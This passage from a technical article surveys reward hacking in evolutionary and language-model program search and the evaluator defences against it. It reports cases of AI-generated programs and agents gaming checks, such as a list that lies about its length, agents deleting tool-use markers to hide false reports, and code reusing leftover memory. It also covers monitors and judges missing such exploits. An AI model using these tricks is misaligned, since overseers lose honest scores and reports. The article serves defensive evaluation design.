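The comments had no practical effect because OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention them to the model and its code for applying edits didn't reject changes outside the marked region. Earlier in the same run, another edit to locked code had reduced a data structure from 22 fields to 5. The run's written rules also required a policy to return exactly k positions, and a working check of that rule would have rejected the program. Poudel and colleagues name an unenforced output rule as part of the cause.

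They discarded the iteration 1,264 result and reported the program from iteration 1,073. They propose a change of about ten lines to make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the marked region, a sentence about the region in the prompt, and a check for policies that keep everything. They have drafted a new version of the starting program that includes some of these changes, but none of their published results use it. They also recommend using a model that reasons before answering, since it would be more likely to respect an unenforced boundary, but they didn't test this.

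### A list with a false length

AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation functions that users supply, but some of its programs have still gamed them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One mathematician reported that the system had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". The study also mentions programs that got high scores by returning a type of object that the evaluation function wasn't designed for.

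The study doesn't show the code, but Python makes this easy. When an evaluator checks the length of an object, Python runs that object's own length method, and a program can define a type of list whose length method returns any number. If the fitness function rewards the number of points in an arrangement, a candidate could return three points in a list that reports a length of 1,000. The candidate's code then runs as part of the evaluation, without any change to the evaluator's own code.

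The same trick could defeat the length check in the cache experiment. An object that contained all 4,096 positions but reported its length as 491 would pass a test that relied on the reported length. Poudel and colleagues don't report this happening, but a designer who adds such a check should convert the candidate's output into an ordinary list before measuring its length.

The critique agent that checked each set-up had a prompt listing common reward hacks the AlphaEvolve team had seen during development. It was effective at finding these, but others still emerged during the runs. This is unsurprising because the agent examined the user's problem description and code before evolution had produced any candidates. It could warn that an evaluator accepted objects of any type, if that was on its list, but it couldn't inspect a class that didn't exist yet.

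The mathematicians dealt with the remaining hacks by trial and error, often starting with a short exploratory run, watching what happened, and restarting with a modified fitness function. One said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The study's evidence comes mainly from interviews, messages and usage logs, and includes no count of the hacks the critique agent caught or missed. The researchers say they have limited evidence that their tools are effective.

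### Missing markers and leftover memory

The Darwin Gödel Machine, an evolutionary system in which a coding agent rewrites its own code, produced a similar failure. Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported in 2025 that its agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when they hadn't. They tried to evolve agents that made fewer false reports, which they detected using markers that the agent's code added when it used a tool. One agent got a high score by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The detector then found no false reports, but the agent hadn't become any more truthful.

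This is a reason not to rely on instructions alone. It also shows the danger of scoring a program using records it writes itself. If the software that runs the tools had kept the record, editing the agent would not have removed it.

The AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI released in 2025, used language models and evolutionary search to write faster programs for Nvidia's graphics processors. The evaluator checked each program's output against that of a slower reference program. Sakana AI later acknowledged that some programs had exploited the way the evaluator handled memory. A program could reuse memory that still held correct results, so it passed the check without doing all the work and appeared to be very fast. Sakana AI credited outside help in finding the problem and revised its evaluator and its claims.

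### Defences, and which failures they would have stopped

The available sources describe defences but don't measure how many hacks each one prevents. We can still work out which defences would have stopped each failure from its mechanism.

#### Separate processes

An evaluator should run candidates in a separate process that has no access to the scoring code or the evaluator's memory. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a thorough version of this in *Evo-Bench*, a benchmark that tests how well language models can improve an agent's harness, or scaffold. The model that edits the harness can read the answers to the validation tasks and the records of earlier attempts, because it needs both to find out what went wrong, but it can write only to the harness and a scratch folder.

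Each test of the harness runs in its own sandbox, a restricted environment with an empty workspace. The agent receives the task without the answers or scoring information. The scoring code, the code that averages the scores, and the count of attempts stay outside the sandbox.

This arrangement would have stopped the AI CUDA Engineer's programs from reusing the correct results, provided the reference program also ran elsewhere, because those results would never have been in the programs' memory. It would also have prevented the false list length if the candidate had to return its answer as plain text, because the evaluator would then parse the text into its own list and count the items. Returning a Python object in a format that preserves its class could reintroduce the problem.

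Separation wouldn't have stopped the cache policies, because they returned too many positions and the evaluator never counted them. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for AlphaEvolve users, recommends putting the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model can't see. This makes it harder for the model to target a particular weakness in the scoring, but the hidden file can still run in the same process as the candidate.

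#### Read-only targets

Candidate programs rarely need the correct answers, so it is safest to keep the answers where candidates can't reach them, as in Evo-Bench. If the target files have to be on the same machine, the candidate should run under a user account that can't change or delete them. Either measure would have prevented GenProg's candidate from deleting the targets, but a program with read-only access can still copy the answers.

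Google Cloud also suggests scanning each program's syntax before running it and rejecting any program that contains one of seven forbidden names: `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` and `setattr`. Banning `os` would catch the most obvious way to delete a file in Python, but the scan would still allow `open`, and opening an existing file for writing erases its contents. It would also miss a redefined Python list, which needs only an ordinary class definition. The scan is a simple first filter, but permissions are more reliable because they apply however the program tries to alter the file.

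#### Checks on every property of the output

The evaluator should check every property the task requires, even the obvious ones. In the cache experiment, a policy that selects individual tokens must now return exactly k distinct positions, all within the text. Checking the count alone would have caught both versions of the missing `[-k:]`. An evaluator for an evolved summariser with a 100-word limit would similarly check that the output is an ordinary string and count the words with its own code.

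The right check can vary between candidates. Some policies in the cache experiment keep or discard blocks of 20 tokens, so they can't always return exactly k positions. For these, Poudel and colleagues require a non-empty set of distinct positions within the text, with the same number for every text in a batch. A policy that returned every position would pass, so the protection depends on the block-selection code choosing the right number. An upper limit of k rounded up to a whole block (500 for a budget of 491) would remove that dependence.

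A designer might instead subtract a penalty for exceeding the budget. Google Cloud warns that AlphaEvolve may ignore a penalty if breaking the rule still gives a higher total, and suggests increasing the penalty substantially. The cache experiment shows why the right size is hard to choose. Suppose the score is

F = RULER score − w × (share of tokens kept − 0.12)

with no penalty for a policy within its budget. A policy that keeps everything then scores 95.7 − 0.88w. To make that lower than FRC's 84.6, w has to be more than 12.6. But if the best honest policy so far scores only 27.0, w has to be more than 78. A penalty that works late in the search may therefore be far too small at the start.

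Poudel and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a violation as an invalid output rather than a low-quality one, so the program never enters the archive. If a violation only lowered the program's score, the program could still enter and become a parent, because a program that scores at least 45 on a first, small test can fill an empty cell even if other cells hold much better programs.

Evaluators can also check how long a program runs. A wall-clock time limit would have stopped GenProg's sleeping programs. Evo-Bench limits each attempt to one hour and 300 steps. Google Cloud also recommends looking for programs that finish in microseconds, since they have probably hard-coded the answer. This check might also have flagged the AI CUDA Engineer's exploits, but that search was meant to find fast programs, so its designer would have needed a realistic estimate of the fastest possible time.

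#### Confirming that locked code is unchanged

Google Cloud recommends comparing the code outside the editable region with the original, as text or by its syntax. This would have caught the second cache failure, at iteration 1,264, and the earlier edit that removed 17 fields. It wouldn't have caught the first cache failure, because the function that lost its `[-k:]` was open to editing at the time. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, putting the code that wrote the markers in a locked part of the agent would have helped.

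A stricter method is to insert only the candidate's editable part into a clean copy of the program for every test. A mistaken edit to the locked part then has no effect, so the designer doesn't need to discard an otherwise useful candidate.

Locked code can behave differently even when its text is identical to the original. In Python, a running program can replace a function by assigning new code to the same name. The comparison would still show the locked text intact, although the program no longer used it. Checking the output in a separate process covers this case because the check doesn't depend on which code produced the answer.

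#### Repeated runs on the same input

Google Cloud also advises running each program twice on the same input and checking that the outputs match, to catch programs that exploit randomness. This check would have stopped none of the failures described in this section, except perhaps by accident. A cache policy that returns every position does so both times, and a program that reuses leftover memory can read the same results from it on the second run.

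The check is more relevant to the digital organisms that passed Ofria's speed test by performing certain tasks only part of the time. If an organism performed them half the time, two runs would disagree in half of cases. Rarer behaviour takes many more runs to detect. If a puzzle randomly accepts an answer one time in 50, two runs disagree only about 4% of the time, and it takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a difference.

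The same advice page recommends fixed random seeds, the starting values that determine a sequence of random numbers. But if the evaluator resets the same seed before each run, a program that draws its answers from that sequence will give the same output twice and pass a check that compares the two runs. The designer should use a different seed for the second run, unless the task itself calls for randomness.

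#### Failing when files are missing

An evaluator that can't find its target files should stop with an error. GenProg's experimenters would then have learned about the deletion immediately, instead of having to explain a sudden run of perfect scores. Neither Google Cloud's advice nor Evo-Bench's description of its controls includes this safeguard, but it takes only a few lines of code to check, before and after each candidate runs, that every target file exists and is unchanged.

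If the files are missing, the designer should restore them and discard any scores awarded since the last successful check. If the designer only gave the current candidate a zero and left the files missing, every later candidate would also get zero, and selection would be as random as it was when everyone had a perfect score. Running each candidate with its own temporary copy of the files it needs also limits the damage to that candidate.

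The same principle applies to missing results. In one Evo-Bench run, a faulty edit crashed the agent on 159 of 160 validation tasks, and the overall score fell to 0.3 out of 100. If the benchmark had averaged only the tasks that finished, success on the one remaining task could have given the broken harness a perfect score.

#### Agents that need access to the web

Some tasks don't allow complete isolation. Evo-Bench includes questions that an agent can answer only by searching the web, where it may find the benchmark's answers. Huang and colleagues therefore scan the output of web and shell tools for patterns associated with benchmark answers. If such material reaches the agent, they record a violation and set the score for that attempt to zero. A search doesn't count as a violation if it finds no such material or if the system blocks it in time.

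An agent could get past a pattern scanner by encoding or paraphrasing what it found. To check for this, Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's coding agent Codex review the complete record of every run, covering both the model that edited the harness and the agent that used it. Of the nine models they tested as editors, only MiniMax M3 showed such behaviour. They set the affected scores to zero and recalculated its result, which still placed it fifth. They don't report how often the audit misses a violation or flags an innocent attempt, and a language-model auditor can make mistakes.

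## Checking a run and its winning candidate

Sandboxes and output checks stop the exploits a designer has foreseen. To find the others, the designer has to examine what the search produces, preferably in a short trial before starting a full run.

### Starting with a small run

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a routine of this kind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They first built an evaluation and ran a small search, then looked at metrics that the search hadn't optimised and worked out why these lagged behind the optimised score. They then ran a larger search, which often exposed new computing bottlenecks to fix. They recommend several runs of increasing length and warn that building a good evaluation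 takes a lot of work.

One early search was for a prompt that would generate jailbreaks, requests worded to get past a safeguard. Some candidates generated jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. Kramár and colleagues mitigated the problem by counting missing responses as failures. They say surprising failures like this were common.

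The same kind of fault appeared in a 1997 university course, where students' programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. Lehman and colleagues recount that one evolved player won many games by immediately making a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and forfeited.

### Comparing the score with a held-out metric

Suppose a designer is evolving a program that simplifies sentences in patient leaflets. The numbers in this example are invented. The fitness function compares the output with a reference, and a held-out metric estimates how well the output keeps the source's meaning in easier words. The designer runs a trial of 40 generations and, at several points during it, scores the current best program on 200 sentences.

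| Generation | Optimised score | Held-out metric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

The optimised score rose from 0.40 to 0.62 while the held-out metric fell from 0.38 to 0.35, so the final program is probably worse than the starting one. Based on the rows in between, the program from generation 20 seems to have been a real improvement and worth keeping.

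The designer should check whether chance could explain the fall. If the change in held-out score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across sentences, the average change over 200 sentences has a standard error of 0.2/√200, or about 0.014. The fall from 0.38 to 0.35 is then about two standard errors, which is suggestive, and the fall from 0.42 to 0.35 is about five. With only 50 sentences, the standard error would be 0.028, and chance could easily explain the fall from 0.38 to 0.35.

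*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) automates the comparison for a system that optimises prompts, mostly for reviewing legal documents. The system warns whenever the pass rate rises on training cases but not on held-out cases. In the example, this rule would trigger warnings at generations 25 and 40. It would also give false alarms late in an honest run, because once real progress stops, the held-out score falls by chance about half the time. A warning is therefore a reason to inspect the candidate, but not to reject it automatically.

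A held-out average can hide a large decline on one kind of input. The table shows some of Kramár and colleagues' results for their starting probe and two that AlphaEvolve produced. The fitness function didn't include jailbreaks.

| Probe | Overall test error | Attacks missed in long texts | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probe | 3.5% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| Evolved, early in the run | 2.9% | 7.8% | 42.3% |
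| Evolved, end of the run | 2.5% | 4.8% | 11.3% |

Overall error fell steadily, but both evolved probes missed far more jailbreaks than the starting probe did. The designer of the simplifier could similarly keep separate held-out scores for sentences with negations, with conditions and with doses.

The search can also select candidates that scored well by chance. Kramár and colleagues believe that much of an early improvement in their run came from random seeds that happened to suit the metric, and the evolved probes improved less on test data than in the search's own scores. They had evaluated about 2,500 designs. If that many candidates were equally good and their scores contained independent, normally distributed noise, the top score would on average be about 3.5 standard deviations too high. Averaging each candidate's score over four seeds would halve that error, and Kramár and colleagues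 did use several seeds per evaluation to reduce the noise.

### Inspecting sudden jumps

In the simplifier's trial, the score rose by 0.08 over the first 20 generations and then by 0.12 in the next five. The designer should find the first program with the higher score, compare its code with its parent's, and run both on the same sentences. Suppose the only difference is an instruction that deletes everything from the word "unless" onwards. "You may stop taking the tablets after a week unless your doctor says otherwise" then becomes "You may stop taking the tablets after a week". The fitness function rewards this deletion because the reference simplifications often drop subordinate clauses.

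A jump isn't proof of an exploit, since one added condition can turn a poor program into a correct one. But some scores are impossible. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, evolved programs that place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, and try to make the sum of the radii as large as possible. The circles' total area can't exceed the area of the square, so

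π(r₁² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1

For a given total area, the sum of the radii is greatest when all the circles are the same size, so it can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. In some runs, programs scored more than 10 billion.

Text metrics seldom have such a useful limit, because the highest possible score may require a perfect match that no program would produce without exploiting the metric. The designer can instead have several people simplify the same sentences independently and score their versions. If an evolved program scores well above all of them, the designer should find out why before trusting the score.

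A serious fault can also produce only a small improvement. In one of Wahi's early prototypes, a language model rated code from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote the model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. The optimiser replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The model then wrote prose without ratings, and the evaluation code filled in a 3 every time. Because 3 was closer to the average reference rating than the model's scattered ratings had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder. Counting the responses that the evaluation code couldn't read would have exposed the fault immediately.

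### Reading outputs

The designer should next read a random sample of the winning program's outputs beside their sources. A sample of 30 has only about a 4% chance of missing a fault that affects one output in ten, but about a 74% chance of missing one that affects one output in a hundred. The designer should therefore also read the sentences where the optimised score rose most while the held-out metric fell. Many of the sentences containing "unless" would probably be among them.

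Whoever reads the winning candidate's output needs to know the subject. Lehman and colleagues describe how Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The evolved layouts scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them. Likewise, a computer scientist might like a medicine leaflet for being short, but a pharmacist would notice that it was missing a warning.

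### Testing altered inputs

If the designer has a guess about what the program does, they can test it by changing inputs in ways that have a known effect on the right answer. "Unless your doctor says otherwise, you may stop taking the tablets after a week" means the same as the earlier version, so it should get much the same simplification. A program that deletes everything from "unless" onwards will return nothing. Changing "a week" to "a month" should change only that phrase in the output. If the output still contains "a week", the program may have stored the answer.

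Wahi also plants canary cases, which are test cases that a system can pass only by cheating. He introduced them after agents got perfect scores by reading stored answers in their environment, when their real score was 68%. For the simplifier, a canary could be an ordinary sentence whose reference is a random string such as "harbour 4471 violin". A program that returns this string has read the reference file. The canary must not count towards fitness, or selection would reward programs for reading the file.

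After repairing the fitness function, the designer should repeat the trial and then start the full run, recording the same measurements throughout. The final winner needs its own audit because a longer search can find rarer exploits. It should also be tested on fresh sentences, because choosing a set-up by its held-out score biases that score upward. If the designer tried ten equally good versions of the set-up and kept the one with the best held-out score, that score would on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. In the example, that is 0.02, which could be mistaken for modest progress.

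### Using a second model to look for exploits

A person can't read every candidate in a run of thousands. Ishibashi and colleagues' system, Vesper, gives this job to a second coding agent. After the evaluator scores a program, the agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper keeps flagged programs out of the parent pool, which should keep one shortcut from taking over in the way described earlier.

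Ishibashi and colleagues ran the circle problem twice in each configuration, each time with a budget of 40 million tokens. In some runs, the agents writing the programs could look up earlier attempts in a database. For runs without the check, the researchers excluded scores above 3 before reporting the best result.

| Model writing the programs | Database available | Programs flagged | Best valid score with the check | Best valid score without it |
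|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.631 | 2.636 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.636 | 2.636 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.612 | 2.636 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.627 | 2.636 |

Ishibashi and colleagues say that the check improved results for the larger model, but the best valid scores in the table are equal or lower with it. The check used part of the token budget, so the larger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. Runs without the check still reached 2.636, even though programs with impossible scores could stay in the parent pool. This may be because the algorithm drew 30% of parents from the lower-scoring four-fifths of programs, so programs with valid scores continued to produce offspring.

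On this problem, a simple limit on the score would have removed the most blatant exploits more easily. Language tasks rarely have such a limit, so a second agent might be more useful there. Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but they compared only two models on one task.

#### How accurate the judges are

Ishibashi and colleagues didn't measure how many exploits their check missed or how many honest programs it flagged. The closest evidence comes from coding agents working on individual problems, not from evolved populations. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard programming problems and editable files containing the tests. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and had language models judge the finished code. They then reviewed by hand every solution that an automated method flagged.

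The tests for nine of the problems were ambiguous or wrong. The solution to one problem can be any pair of numbers that meets a condition. When the input is 1, any pair (A, 1) is correct where A is a positive whole number, but the tests accept only (20250126, 1). The table shows how often each agent wrote test answers into its code instead of writing a general solution.

| Agent | 145 clear problems | Nine ambiguous problems |
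|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22% |

If a test case rejects correct answers, a candidate may be able to pass it only by copying the expected answer. A high rate of exploits on one test case can therefore mean that the test case is faulty. A text task has the same problem when its only reference text excludes good alternatives.

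On the clear problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes as judges, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution. This is encouraging, but there were very few exploits to catch. The 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code included only 12, and the rates in the table suggest that about four of those were on clear problems. Gabor and colleagues report that other researchers have had less success with judges, particularly on larger codebases.

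Held-out tests added little to what the judges found. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were exploits, three used rules of thumb that didn't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other solutions used a rule of thumb and passed every test, because the held-out tests had the same gaps as the visible ones. Some agents copied only a few answers and failed even the visible tests.

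Held-out metrics can still be useful for evolutionary search. Gabor and colleagues wanted to identify each exploit, but a designer first needs to know whether the score is inflated overall. Held-out metrics did reveal this for evolved translations. They can also work quite differently from the fitness function, unlike tests drawn from the same set.

Across all the problems, GPT-5 missed 16.7% of exploits and wrongly flagged 1% of other solutions. Gabor and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found the same miss rate on more complex tasks but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. If Vesper's check had the error rates METR found, and a run of 1,000 programs included 80 exploits, the check would leave about 13 exploits in the parent pool and remove about 42 legitimate programs.

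### How the form of a candidate affects the audit

Evolved bytecode, such as the raw byte sequences in bob1029's system, is hard to audit by reading. It has no names or comments, and random mutation can leave many instructions that do nothing. The designer can delete one instruction at a time and keep each deletion that doesn't change the outputs. What remains may be short enough to follow step by step. The designer can also record which memory addresses the program reads. If a program meant to simplify sentences never reads the second half of a sentence, it can't be simplifying that half.

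Code written by a language model is easier to read, but its comments may be misleading. Late in Kramár and colleagues' run, the best programs contained comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the prompts had asked for crazy ideas. In ACES, comments listed skills that the puzzles didn't need. The designer should therefore judge such a program by what its code does.

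Evolved prompts are written in ordinary language, so they may describe an exploit outright. Biddulph and Carroll tested this in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), using a method called GEPA. A language model answers some examples under the current prompt. A second model sees the examples, responses and rewards, and writes a prompt intended to earn more. GEPA keeps the best prompts and repeats the process. Biddulph and Carroll used three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

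- In multiple-choice questions, half of which included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, the reward favoured following the hint when there was one.
- In conversations about false or speculative beliefs, the reward favoured agreeing with users whose history showed uncritical trust in AI.
- In word chains such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE, the model had to criticise its own chain. A judge read the criticism, so admitting a flaw could lower the reward.

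They also trained models on the same tasks with reinforcement learning and compared cases with similar rates of exploitation. They checked whether GEPA's prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models' written reasoning mentioned it. A significant majority of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described it, and they did so more consistently than the trained models' reasoning on all three tasks. One prompt for the second task instructed the model to look for signs of trust in the user's history and then either debunk or confirm the belief. For a trusting user, another version included the statement "The user's suspicion is objectively true".

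Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them in writing, so the comparison probably favoured prompts. The gap might be smaller for exploits that take several steps to plan.

#### Removing the exploit from a prompt

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the exploitative instructions and keep the useful ones. This generally reduced exploitation and improved performance on the intended task. They also shortened prompts by removing parts that didn't contribute to the reward, much as a designer can remove bytecode instructions that have no effect. Each run produces only one final prompt, so they think it is feasible for a person to inspect it carefully.

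The method occasionally failed because the language model removed the main description of the exploit but left phrases that still encouraged it indirectly, so exploitation fell but didn't stop. A prompt also doesn't have to mention something the model already does unprompted. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out the self-criticism before any optimisation, so Biddulph and Carroll had to ask it for as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid before they could test whether the reward encouraged it to hide flaws.

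On two of the three tasks, no evolved prompt matched the reward from reinforcement learning, so some high-reward strategies may be hard to put into words. Wahi, in his comparison of optimisation methods, also warns that a small change to a prompt can greatly affect behaviour in ways that aren't apparent from the wording. The designer should therefore score the edited prompt again on both metrics. If the optimised score falls and the held-out metric rises, the deleted text was probably an exploit. The designer should also run the original, unevolved prompt to see which exploits the model uses without being told to.

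### When the search adapts to the check

If a check decides which candidates survive, selection favours those that pass it, whether or not they have the property the check is meant to test. The clearest recorded case is Ofria's digital organisms, which stopped copying themselves when they recognised the inputs of his speed test.

After Ofria randomised the test's inputs, some organisms still got through by performing the speed-boosting tasks only part of the time. Such an organism risks removal only when it is tested, and if it passes, it keeps its advantage for many generations. Suppose it has a 50% chance of passing and then leaves 10% more descendants per generation than its competitors. After seven generations, its expected number of descendants is 0.5 × 1.1⁷, or 0.97 times that of a competitor that always passes. After eight, it is 1.07 times as large, which more than makes up for the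 risk of removal. Ofria's final solution, tracking speeds along each line of descent, worked because it measured the behaviour he wanted to prevent where that behaviour gave an advantage.

A second agent that screens the parent pool creates similar pressure. If it misses exploits that look like ordinary error handling, those exploits survive and reproduce while obvious ones disappear, so the share of flagged programs may fall even though exploitation continues. In Wahi's system, the optimiser receives the reason for each rejection and has up to three attempts to revise its proposal. He acknowledges that this can make proposals better at satisfying the grader without making them better at the task.

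Mechanical rules are the safest filters to put inside the search. In the cache experiment, for example, a program can't use persuasive text to get past a correct count of the tokens it kept. In Wahi's system, a proposal that fails a mechanical check is rejected even if the language model approves it. The designer should also have at least one check whose results go only to people and never affect selection. This check will lose some of its independence each time the designer changes the set-up because of its results, but ten such changes will weaken it far less than using it on every candidate during the search.

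#### Patching one exploit and finding another

Lehman describes the usual response to reward hacking as a cycle. An intuitive fitness function produces a result that makes sense only in hindsight. The experimenter patches the function, but the search may then find a different exploit that requires another patch.

Peter Krcah went through this cycle when he evolved simulated creatures to jump. He first measured the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold, but when he watched the creatures, he saw long, top-heavy poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

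Both measures followed a single point on the body, but in a jump the whole body leaves the ground. If Krcah had measured the height of the body's lowest point at each moment, a tower would have scored nothing and a toppling pole very little. A patch that states what the task requires usually works for longer than one that forbids the latest exploit. For the simplifier, a ban on deleting text after "unless" may lead to programs that delete text after "except". Requiring every condition in the source to appear in the output would prevent both deletions, if the designer can detect conditions reliably.

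Sometimes the list of requirements is too long to complete. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested energy model as the fitness function. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists changed the model to forbid this, the search found arrangements that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman suggests having people help select candidates, but notes that they tire of rating them, so this works only for small runs or with a model that learns to predict their choices.

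The designer can at least keep old exploits from returning by saving the program or text behind each one an audit uncovers, and scoring the whole collection after every change to the fitness function. The collection should also include trivial outputs and some good answers written by people. If a patch lowers the score of the good answers, it is probably penalising legitimate solutions along with the exploit.
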